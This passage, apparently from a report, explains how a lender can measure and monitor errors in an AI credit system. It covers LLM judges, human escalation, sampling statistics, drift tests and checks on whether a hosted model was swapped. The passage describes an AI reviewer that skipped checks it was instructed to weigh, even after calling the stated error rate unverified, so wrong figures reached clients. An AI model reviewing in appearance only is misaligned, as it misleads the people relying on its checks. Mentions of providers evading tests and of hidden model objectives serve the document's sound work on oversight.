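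Asking the same model several times doesn't solve this. When Rhodes had a model read each record five times, it usually gave the same answer every time, whether or not the condition needed judgement. Rhodes had hoped that the answers would vary more on conditions that did. Rhodes also tried accepting a check if it agreed with a separate reference judge, but high agreement did not reliably identify the conditions that code could settle. Rhodes attributes this to the judge having the same blind spots as the other models.

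A judge may also be biased towards text that resembles its own. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) cites an experiment with 2,245 job profiles in which language models favoured applications written by a model from their own family. If the lender's system and its judge come from the same family, the judge may too readily accept the system's explanation for a refusal.

The judge and the system can make the same mistake even if their models are unrelated. If both read the plumber's income from the same outdated record, the judge will wrongly confirm the refusal. Giving the judge the payslip might help more than switching to a better judge model, because the judge would then have evidence that the system didn't use.

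### Sending doubtful cases to people

Escalation means sending a decision from an automatic check to a more costly one, usually review by a person. The lender could do this in stages. A cheap checker reads all one million decisions, a stronger judge reads the 58,500 it flags, and people read those the judge leaves unresolved.

Suppose the stronger judge correctly clears 80% of the false alarms but also clears 10% of the real errors. Reviewers then get 18,000 files, so the lender needs two reviewers instead of six. It saves about €270,000 a year in reviewers' time and spends perhaps $3,000 on the second judge. But 900 of the errors that the first checker found no longer reach a reviewer. If reviewers would have corrected 70% of those, the lender saves about €430 for each correction that is no longer made.

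Another method is to run several judges on each decision and escalate when they disagree. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen and Opus, which agreed on 89.7% of the 234 pairs, leaving the rest for a person to decide. On the pairs where the judges agreed, their kappa with the human labels was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for a majority vote on all the pairs. The researchers point out that the score rose because people took over the hardest cases, not because the judges improved.

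If its judges disagreed equally often, the lender would need about 11 people to review the 103,000 decisions a year it would have to send them. Disagreement might be less common on ordinary files. Qwen and Opus gave the same verdict on 95.5% of 1,241 other pairs, most of them not selected for difficulty.

This method works only if all the judges are reasonably good. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini disagreed on 154 pairs, and GPT-5.4 mini was right on 142 of them, so the disagreements mostly reflected GPT-4o mini's errors. When the researchers added GPT-4o mini as a fourth judge, the share of pairs on which all the judges agreed fell from 89.7% to 29%, which would have left people to decide the other 71%. The researchers advise first checking which judge is right when they disagree, using cases that people have labelled. If one judge is nearly always right, the lender should use that judge alone.

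Judges may also disagree because the requirement is unclear. Dussert proposes using a panel of judges to assess compliance with rules such as the GDPR and treating strong disagreement as a sign that a person should interpret the rule. If the lender's judges kept disagreeing about "stable income", it could write a better definition. Dussert has not yet tested whether disagreement identifies unclear rules. In a preliminary test on 49 cases, four small models agreed with the reference labels between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. With judges like these, some disagreements would come from the order of the questions rather than the rule.

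If people review only the decisions on which models disagree, they miss the mistakes that all the models share. The four models in Rhodes's study disagreed on 65% of the AI Act's conditions but on only 33% of the credit agent's, where their unanimous answers were less reliable. A lender that sent people only the disagreements would have had them review a smaller share of the credit agent's conditions, even though a larger share of the unreviewed answers were wrong.

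### AI reviewers that check everything or nothing

A more capable checker can look things up before giving a verdict. When the AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* could choose how many lines of the company accounts to look up, it nearly always chose either none or nine, which was enough to check the whole draft.

The reviewer was told that each lookup took three minutes and that an error reaching the client would use up ten hours. It was also told the true error rate. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. In 96% of 120 reviews, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in about three in four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them.

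This is close to what the instructions implied, but it could be a problem for the lender. If the lender told an AI reviewer that 1% of decisions were wrong and gave it similar costs, the reviewer might pass most files without opening a payslip.

The result is worse if the stated error rate is too low. In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but the reviewer was told 3%. It made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true rate, no briefs did. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% as unverified and then checked nothing.

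Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Every error that got through came from a review that hadn't looked up such a line. This was one model doing one task, with costs written into its instructions, so other reviewers may behave differently. The lender could fairly easily try requiring the reviewer to open the payslip and the credit record for every file, and use the software's logs to check whether it did.

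It could also leave the error rate out of the reviewer's instructions. In a separate test with 20 drafts, the reviewer had no information about how reliable they were, and it checked every line of all 20. None of the drafts contained an error. Drafting and reviewing them cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write them without a review.

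## What can be learned from checking a sample?

If the lender only wants to estimate how many decisions are wrong, it can review a random sample instead of every decision. In a random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. Reviewing only the first few thousand applications in January could give a misleading estimate, because people who borrow after Christmas may differ from those who borrow in June.

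### How large does the sample have to be?

Suppose a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, and the lender wants its estimate to fall within a margin *m* of *p* in 95% of samples. It then has to review about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

files. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, where 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. With *p* = 1% and *m* = 0.2 percentage points, *n* is about 9,500. One reviewer can check 9,600 files a year, so the estimate costs roughly one reviewer's year, or €63,000.

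The number of decisions doesn't appear in the formula. If 1% of the lender's decisions are wrong, a file picked at random has a 1% chance of being wrong whether the lender made 100,000 decisions or 10 million. The total matters only if the sample is a large part of it, because few files then remain unread. The table includes a correction for this.

| Decisions per year | Reviews needed for 1% ± 0.2 points | Share of decisions reviewed |
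|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 6,400 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 8,700 | 8.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 9,400 | 0.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 9,500 | 0.1% |

If the lender grew tenfold, it could still measure its error rate with one reviewer, whereas reviewing every decision would take 1,040. But halving the margin of error to 0.1 percentage points would quadruple the sample to about 38,000.

However, a sample of 9,500 contains only about 95 of the 10,000 wrong decisions. Even if the reviewer corrects all of them, about 9,905 people are left with a wrong decision. The estimate can still help the lender decide whether to pay for more review or complain to the vendor.

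### What if reviewers find no errors?

Suppose the vendor promises fewer than 1 error in 10,000 decisions, and the lender's reviewers find none in a random sample. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* files is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The lender can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which puts the error rate below about 3/*n* when *n* cases contain no errors. After 300 reviews that find no errors, the error rate could still be 1%.

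To rule out 1 error in 10,000, the lender needs about 30,000 clean reviews, which would take three reviewers a year and cost €200,000. A single error raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the lender would then need around 47,000 reviews in total, with no further errors. Even a system that meets the vendor's promised error rate will often fail this test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, the chance of 30,000 clean reviews is only 22%.

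### Separate figures for separate groups

An overall error rate of 1% could hide a rate of 5% among self-employed applicants. If the lender wants a separate estimate for each of 20 groups of 50,000 applicants, with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points, it needs nearly 8,000 reviews per group, or about 160,000 in total. That would take 17 reviewers and cost €1.1 million a year in total.

If the lender instead divides its original 9,500 reviews equally among the 20 groups, each group gets 475 reviews, with about five errors and a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. The lender could probably spot a group with a 5% error rate but not one with a 1.5% rate. If it calculates a separate 95% interval for each group, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses its group's true error rate.

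Error rates are hardest to measure for small groups. A group with 10,000 applicants a year would appear about 95 times in the random sample, with perhaps one error. The lender can review more of that group's files, but it would have to read almost half of them to get the margin of error down to 0.2 percentage points.

### When the reviewers make mistakes

All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch 70% of errors, a true error rate of 1% looks like 0.7%. A larger sample doesn't correct this. With 9,500 reviews, the lender would report 0.7% plus or minus 0.17 points, a range that excludes the true rate.

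Reviewers can also mistake right decisions for wrong ones. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula that covers both kinds of mistake. If *q* is the true error rate, *d* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch and *w* the share of right decisions that they call wrong, the rate they report is

*d* × *q* + *w* × (1 − *q*)

Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of those but also call 1% of the correct decisions wrong. They would report an error rate of 1.69%. If they called only 0.3% of the correct decisions wrong, they would report almost exactly 1%, but only because the errors they missed and the correct decisions they called wrong would nearly cancel out. About 30% of the decisions they called wrong would be correct.

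The lender can reduce both problems. A panel could re-examine the files that a reviewer with *w* = 1% calls wrong, which takes little work because there are only about 160. The lender can also estimate the catch rate, *d*, by seeding files with known errors. But if reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded errors, the true catch rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 78%. An observed error rate of 0.7% would then mean a true rate between 0.9% and 1.2%, before counting sampling error. Choi and colleagues note that more reviews can't remove this extra uncertainty. If the lender knows nothing about its reviewers' reliability, it generally can't work out the true rate from one verdict per file.

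### Correcting a checker's count

The lender's checker reads all one million files, so its verdicts could help estimate the error rate. But it flags 58,500 files, or 5.85%, when only 1% of decisions are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains why the raw count is biased and how to correct it using the checker's error rates. The correction is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after two epidemiologists who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

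If the checker's sensitivity is *s* and its false-positive rate is *f*, the share it flags is *s* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*). Solving for *q* gives

*q* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For the lender, that is (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1.0%. But the result depends heavily on *f*.

| False-positive rate the lender assumes | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2.15% |
| 5% | 1.00% |
| 6% | −0.18% |

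The assumed sensitivity matters much less than the assumed false alarm rate. If the lender assumed a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, it would estimate an error rate of 1.13%. The false alarm rate matters more because most flags are false alarms, and a small mistake about how often they occur is as large as the error rate itself.

The lender therefore needs people to label many files just to measure *f*. By the formula in Choi and colleagues, it would need about 64,000 labels to estimate the error rate within 0.2 points this way, nearly seven times as many as for a plain random sample. That is the ideal case, because the formula leaves out the work of finding enough wrong decisions to calibrate the checker on.

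Choi and colleagues also tested how often using a model as a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Eight language models judged each other's answers to two sets of multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of models per set. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than direct review for only 6 pairs on the text questions and for none on the questions with images. The largest reduction was about 30%, when GPT-5.5 judged a small Llama model. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as direct review.

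A checker can be highly accurate and still be bad at telling right decisions from wrong ones. One that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of the lender's decisions but catch no errors. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) similarly warns that a statistical test based on an AI's verdicts can be unreliable even if those verdicts usually agree with people's.

The lender also shouldn't take *f* from somebody else's data. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so they generally don't carry over from one AI agent to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing one calibration between models without a specific reason. If the lender used a false-positive rate of 4% that the vendor had measured at another bank, it would estimate an error rate more than twice the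 true one.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with the share of all decisions that the checker flags and corrects it using a random sample that people have also reviewed, so the lender doesn't need to know *s* or *f*. Suppose the checker flags 5.85% of the sample and people find that 1% of the sample is wrong. The difference is −4.85 points. Adding this to the 5.85% that the checker flags overall gives an estimate of 1%. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the correction the "rectifier". If the checker flagged half of all decisions, the correction would be larger, but the estimate would still be right on average.

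The estimate would not necessarily be precise. The lender's checker and its human reviewers disagree on about 5% of files, mostly because of false alarms, and the number of false alarms in the sample varies by chance. With 9,500 human reviews, the margin of error would be 0.44 percentage points, more than twice as wide as if the lender had ignored the checker.

Later versions such as PPI++ therefore adjust how much weight the checker gets. For the lender, the best weight is about 15%. The lender starts with the error rate that people found in the sample and adjusts it slightly if the sample happens to contain unusually many or few flagged files. For example, if 6.5% of the sample is flagged instead of the expected 5.85%, the lender subtracts 15% of the difference, or about 0.1 percentage points, from the error rate.

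| Method | Human reviews needed for 1% ± 0.2 points |
|---|---|
| Random sample without the checker | 9,500 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with human labels used only to calibrate the checker | 64,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, checker at full weight | 46,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference, checker at its best weight | 8,300 |

With the best weight, the lender saves about 13% of its reviews, worth around €8,000 a year. This saving equals the squared correlation between the checker's verdicts and the human reviewers' verdicts. The saving would be 42% if the checker's false-positive rate were 1% instead of 5%. At the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured on database queries, it would be about 7% for GPT-5.4 mini and 18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

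Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the conditions under which prediction-powered estimates are more precise than Rogan–Gladen corrections. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also says the saving depends on the squared correlation. It recommends choosing the files for human review at random, tuning the judge on different files, and collecting at least 30 human labels per condition. The lender would need far more, because 30 random loan files have a 74% chance of containing no wrong decision.

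### Limiting what the checker's error rates can be

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to get more out of a small number of human labels. It estimates the error rate, the judge's sensitivity and the judge's false-positive rate together, by finding the combination that makes the observed human labels and judge verdicts most probable. The judge's two rates must stay within a range that is plausible given the labelled files. For example, if people have labelled 500 files and the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of the correct ones, the method excludes a false-positive rate of 15%, even if that would fit the remaining verdicts slightly better. The range narrows as people label more files.

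The researchers tested the method on a classifier of toxic comments and on a language model that sometimes gave unsafe answers. Its mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, was up to about 9% lower than that of the best methods that didn't divide the cases into groups. For an unbiased estimate, adding about 10% more labels would reduce the error by the same amount. A version that treated cases separately according to the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. Both versions helped most when there were few human labels.

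The estimate will be biased if the allowed range excludes the judge's true error rate, and in the simplified case that Shen and colleagues analyse, more data don't remove the bias. At an error rate of 1%, a mistake about the judge's false-positive rate shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equally large mistake about its sensitivity. Their theory also assumes fixed values for the judge, whereas the method they tested uses ranges based on the same human labels it then analyses. The lender, with thousands of labels and rare errors, would probably gain less than 9%.

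### Looking where errors are likely

A random sample contains one wrong decision in every 100 files. If the lender wants to correct errors rather than count them, it should review files where the decision is more likely to be wrong, such as those its checker flags. About 15% of flagged files have wrong decisions.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, reports a much larger gain. The tool changes the sex, race and age group in an applicant's file to those of the advantaged group, scores the file again and measures how much the score changes. An applicant counts as harmed if the system rejected her but would have accepted her with the changed details. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes found 55% of the harmed applicants, while reviewing 5% chosen at random, or chosen from disadvantaged groups, found about 6%.

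The gain shrinks quickly after that. People would have to review 34% of decisions to find 80% of harmed applicants, and 54% to find 90%.

The study mainly used US census records in place of real hiring decisions, with an income above $50,000 standing in for "advance to the next round". Barach trained a simple model on these records to do the scoring. A second test used the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. The study involved no human reviewers.

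The definition of harm also makes the result look more useful than it is. The tool calculates whether a changed file would have been accepted, so it could list every harmed applicant without any review. The 55% shows only how well the size of the score change ranks applicants. A wrongful refusal caused by an outdated income figure would not count as harm, and the tool would not check for it.

### Why targeted cases can't give the overall rate

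About 0.9% of the 14,653 decisions in Barach's test data were harmful, or roughly 132. Among the 733 decisions with the largest score changes (the top 5%), about 73 were harmful, or 10%. Someone who checked only those decisions and assumed the rest were similar would overestimate the rate elevenfold.

The lender would make the same mistake if it applied the 15% error rate among flagged files to all one million decisions and concluded that 150,000 were wrong. It would also be a mistake to assume that every unflagged decision is right, because 1,000 of them are wrong. If reviewers find 9,000 errors among the 58,500 flagged files and nobody reads the rest, the total number of errors could in principle be anything from 9,000 to 950,500.

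The solution is to sample the unflagged files as well. Suppose the lender reviews 1,000 random flagged files and finds 154 errors, and reviews 5,000 random unflagged files and finds 5. It then weights each rate by the group's share of all decisions:

5.85% × 15.4% + 94.15% × 0.1% ≈ 1.0%

The margin is about 0.16 percentage points, though this is approximate because it depends on a handful of errors among the unflagged files. With 6,000 reviews, the lender gets a more precise estimate than with 9,500 purely random ones, and finds 159 errors instead of 95. The lender has to keep track of which group each file came from, because dividing 159 by 6,000 would give 2.65%, which overstates the error rate.

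So the checker's verdicts are more useful for choosing which files to review than for correcting an average afterwards. Even if the verdicts are inaccurate, the estimate is right on average as long as the lender picks files at random within each group and weights the groups correctly. It is less precise, though, if the verdicts don't separate good decisions from bad ones.

Choi and colleagues tested a similar design on answers by GPT-5.5, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error of the accuracy estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of reviews, but 2.46 when larger groups got proportionally more. Most answers were in one or two groups, so with equal numbers too many reviews went to the small ones. Even a perfect allocation, based on each group's true variability, would have reduced the error only to 2.41. The lender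 can gain more from sampling its groups at different rates because its flagged files are about 145 times as likely to contain an error as its unflagged ones.

### Checking every week without constant false alarms

Error rates can drift because the applicants change, the vendor updates the model or the lender's own data get worse. Suppose the lender spreads its 9,500 reviews over the year, about 183 a week, and tests each week whether the error rate has risen. It uses the common 5% level, which means that a test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

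1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

On average, there will be 2.6 false alarms a year.

The lender could make each test stricter. Dividing 5% by 52 gives a level of about 0.1% per week, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year below 5%. But the lender must then decide in advance how often to test, and it will take longer to notice a real problem. Small weekly samples already make problems hard to detect. The reviewer expects about two errors in 183 files, and if the error rate doubles, an alarm set at five errors has only about a 30% chance of going off in a given week.

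An anytime-valid test keeps its limit on false alarms however often the lender looks at the results. One way to build it is as a series of imaginary bets that the error rate is above 1%. The lender starts with €1. Each wrong decision that the reviewer finds doubles the money, and each right decision reduces it by about 1%, or more exactly multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the true error rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

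0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1

The bets are therefore fair, and the lender shouldn't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance that a series of fair bets ever turns €1 into €20 is at most 1 in 20. If the lender raises an alarm only when its €1 has grown to €20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if it checks its total after every file.

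If the error rate is 2% from the start, the money reaches €20 after roughly 800 files, or four to five weeks. The test is much slower if the rate rises later. After six months at 1%, the lender would typically have less than a ten-thousandth of a cent left, and would need about another six months at 2% to reach €20. The lender can avoid this delay by restarting with €1 every quarter and raising the alarm at €80, which still limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% a year.

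The same idea works with an automated checker. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines several LLM judges with random human reviews. In simulations, its statistical guarantee held even when all the judges were biased or failed on the same roughly 8% of cases, because the guarantee depends on the random human reviews. Worse judges only increase the number of cases people have to review.

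### Did the system change, or the checker?

Many organisations track a checker's verdicts instead of paying people to review files every week. On the lender's dashboard, a rise in wrong decisions could look almost identical to a change in the checker. If the true error rate doubles to 2%, the number of flags rises from 58,500 to 67,000 a year. If the decisions stay the same but an update raises the checker's false-positive rate from 5% to 6%, the number rises to 68,400.

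Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of cases, called anchors, that people have already labelled. The anchors and their labels don't change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones shifts, the judge must have changed. A separate test checks for falling scores on new cases. If only that test raises an alarm, the method attributes the drop to the system. If the anchor check also raises an alarm, either before the other test or within a set number of cases after it, the method attributes the drop to the judge.

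Li tried this on two public datasets, one of answers by AI assistants and one of summaries, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Each run had 1,200 cases, and the change came at case 300. The judge rescored one of 200 anchors after every five cases. In one experiment, Li silently replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on the answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, and never attributed it to the system. But avoiding that mistake was easy in this test, because the alarm for the system responds only to falling scores.

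In a harder experiment, Li told the original judge to be stricter, so that its scores fell as if the answers had got worse. The method attributed the drop to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the answers and in all 120 on the summaries. In half of these runs, the system had also got worse. The method still attributes the drop to the judge in such cases, because the other alarm can't be trusted until the judge is fixed. An organisation that stopped investigating at that point would miss the system's decline.

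The number of anchors matters a lot. In a test with an artificial drop in the judge's scores, Li used only 50 anchors and rescored one after every 20 cases. On the answers, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm for new cases went off long before the judge had rescored enough anchors.

Li also tested the common practice of repeating an ordinary statistical test on a rolling window of anchor scores. In runs where nothing had changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time on the answers and 67% on the summaries, compared with about 3% for the anytime-valid test. Li's full monitoring method cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every case. It was weaker at its original purpose of detecting real declines in the system being checked, which it did in only 41 of 60 runs on the answers but 56 of 60 on the summaries.

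A careful human decision takes half an hour and costs €30, so 200 anchors would cost the lender €6,000. A random 200 files would contain only about two wrong decisions, so the lender should deliberately include more, perhaps enough to make up half the anchors. It can do this because the anchors only have to reveal a change in the checker, not estimate an error rate. Li's test pools all the anchors, so it could miss a change that affects only self-employed applicants. The human labels can also become outdated. If the lender lowers its limit on debt payments from 40% to 35% of income, some refusals that were wrong become right, and people have to relabel those anchors.

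## What can each side see that the other cannot?

A rise in the lender's error rate may come from its applicants, its own data or the vendor's model, and the lender can directly examine only the first two. Suppose the vendor's product now uses a language model that the lender reaches through an online interface. The lender's software sends the applicant's income, debts and employment history, and gets back a score with a short reason. The model runs on the vendor's computers, but the vendor doesn't see the applicant's payslips, which stay with the lender.

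### What the lender cannot see

According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), customers of hosted models typically see only a fixed interface and control neither the sampling of the model's answers nor its internal logs, so they cannot run several checks.

| What the lender usually lacks | What it therefore can't do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Compare a new applicant with the cases the model learned from |
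| Activations, the numbers a model computes internally on the way to an answer | Run detectors that look for signs of error in those numbers |
| Full reasoning, if the interface returns only a summary | Search the steps before the answer for a forbidden reason, such as ethnic origin |
| The vendor's result for each test case | Recalculate the accuracy for its own mix of applicants |
| Notice of changes | Know when its own error estimates are out of date |

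Detectors that use a model's activations add little computation because the model already produces the activations when it makes a decision. A small classifier can process them while the model runs, whereas an LLM judge has to process the whole application again. The vendor could run such a detector on every decision, but the lender can't, because the interface returns only the score and the reason.

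*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internals. It also describes an exercise in which several teams tried to find a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. But access doesn't guarantee a reliable check. The report cites promising early results from monitoring a model's reasoning, but also a need for more research.

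The lender could fill some of these gaps by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It would then have the activations and the full reasoning, and it would control when the version changed. It would probably still lack the training data, and it would need its own computers and engineers. If it built its own scoring system on the model, it would also take on the provider's duties.

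### What the vendor cannot see

The vendor lacks other things. Take the plumber whose loan the system refused. The vendor's log contains an outdated income figure, her debts and a low score. It doesn't contain:

- her file, including a payslip that shows her real income
- the lender's rules and the exceptions that loan officers may make
- the final decision, if a loan officer later overturned the refusal
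- the outcome, meaning whether she repaid a loan she eventually got.

The vendor may know even less if it builds on another company's model. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers of such models don't know how people use them unless their customers monitor that use and report it.

The lender is better placed to check a decision because it has most of the evidence, whether "right" means following the rules, matching the outcome or agreeing with a competent person. The vendor is better placed to find out why the model made a mistake. A loan officer can see that a refusal contradicts the payslip, but if the lender sent the right income, only the vendor can investigate how the model arrived at the wrong answer.

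### Changes that nobody announces

A vendor can change a hosted model without the lender installing anything. The vendor might compress the model to save money, rewrite the standing instructions that accompany every request, or send some requests to a cheaper model.

Some changes are accidental. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recall in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded its Claude models' answers for weeks before anyone detected the faults. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model. At that rate, about 3,000 of the lender's applications a week would get a degraded answer.

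Unexplained changes seem to be common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies offer a particular model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, though none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details. Without confirmation from the providers, outsiders don't know how many of the changes were real or made the answers worse.

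If the vendor's product were a conventional scoring formula, the lender could detect changes by rescoring a fixed set of old applications every week. The same inputs should give the same scores, so any difference would prove that something had changed. A set of 200 applications has an 18% chance of revealing a change that affects one application in 1,000, and a set of 3,000 has a 95% chance. But a language model can give different answers to the same question even if nothing has changed, so the lender needs a statistical test.

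### Testing which model answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model it claimed to offer. With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a real difference. Each test of a commercial service cost less than $1. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the published models.

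However, two honest companies can serve the same model with different settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describe a test that tries to allow for this:

1. The tester sends 200 different prompts to the service and collects one answer to each.
2. The tester runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising it finds each token, a word or part of a word, in each answer. The surprise *s* is minus the logarithm of the token's probability. If *H* is the average surprise expected at that point and *σ*² its variance, the answer's score is *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σ*σ*²), summed over all tokens. A typical answer scores close to 0.
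3. The tester looks for the temperature setting at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, so this removes much of their effect.
4. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. The limit, between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, comes from running the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

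An answer from a different model tends to contain words to which the claimed model assigns low probability at any temperature, so it still stands out after the third step.

Mei and colleagues tested this by mixing answers from substitute models into answers from the genuine one. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, 200 requests gave at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 settings. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 ordinary endpoints. Adapted versions of two older tests (from Gao and colleagues and from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025) had no power to detect substitutes from short answers when they had to allow for the same legitimate differences.

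The result depends heavily on which model is substituted. The table shows the power when 10% of long answers came from a model other than Qwen3.8-27B, the one the service claimed to offer.

| Substitute | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another company, DeepSeek | 100% | 100% |
| The previous Qwen release, served by an outside company | 69% | 93% |
| The previous Qwen release, served by its developer | 0% | 0% |

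A test with 200 requests cost less than $0.16, not counting two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), so the lender could run it every week for about $8 a year plus the GPU time. But the test needs a copy of the claimed model, so it doesn't work for models whose parameters the developer keeps secret. It also misses rare substitutions. If the vendor sent 1% of requests to another model, that model would affect 10,000 of the lender's decisions a year but produce only about two of the 200 test answers, which is too few to trigger the alarm.

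Another obstacle is that the vendor's standing instructions can set off the test. One endpoint openly added its own instructions to every request, and the test raised an alarm in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% of trials with long ones. The lender's vendor almost certainly adds instructions about credit, so the lender would have to know them to calibrate the test.

### Comparing the model with its own past

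The test by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues doesn't need a copy of the model. It uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, most prompts always produce the same first word, but these sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can make one of the two words clearly more likely. The tester records 50 answers to each of five such prompts at the start, and later compares them with three new answers to each.

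Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One company's public changelog confirmed that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. Testing an endpoint every hour would cost about $0.52 a year, though the researchers chose cheap endpoints. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, they found suitable prompts for 78%. They could not test two endpoints because the interface hid the model's reasoning, which comes before the visible answer.

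This test can show that the model has changed since the lender's first sample, but not that the first sample came from the version the vendor assessed. The vendor could fix this by publishing reference answers from the assessed version. An alarm doesn't show whether decisions have got worse, so the lender would have to review a new random sample of them. If the vendor's interface accepts only loan applications, the lender can't send these prompts.

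A dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no software test reliably works for every service against a provider determined to cheat. Using old loan applications as prompts would at least make the lender's tests harder to recognise.

### Proving which model ran

Hardware attestation offers stronger evidence. The vendor runs the model in a protected part of a processor, which computes a digital fingerprint of the loaded software and model and signs it with a key the vendor can't copy. The lender compares this fingerprint with that of the assessed version. Cai and colleagues point out that the lender then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the vendor. The vendor also has to cooperate, and somebody has to publish a fingerprint that others can verify.

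The slowdown from protection seems manageable. In tests by Cai and colleagues with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor, protection reduced output by 15% when the processor handled one request at a time, but by only 3% when it handled 64 at once. The wait for the first word increased by 9% (6 milliseconds) with one request and by 16% (11 milliseconds) with 64. These figures are from 2025 and cover one small model, so larger systems may behave differently.

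A cryptographic proof of computation can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's parameters, but it takes much more computation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. At five minutes each, proofs for the lender's million decisions would take one machine nine and a half years. They also mention TOPLOC, a 2025 method that greatly reduces the extra computation but still needs the provider's cooperation.

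None of these methods can show that an answer was right. If the lender sends an outdated income figure for the plumber, attestation will confirm that the assessed model refused her, but the refusal will still be wrong. Attestation would help in a dispute, though, because the vendor couldn't blame the refusal on a different version of the model.

### How the AI Act connects the two

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. According to Mondaq's summary of guides by AESIA, this includes turning data from the system into indicators, setting automatic alerts and regularly measuring accuracy. The provider can record response times and scores on its own, but it can't measure accuracy without knowing which decisions were wrong. Article 26 requires deployers to pass on information to the provider "where relevant".

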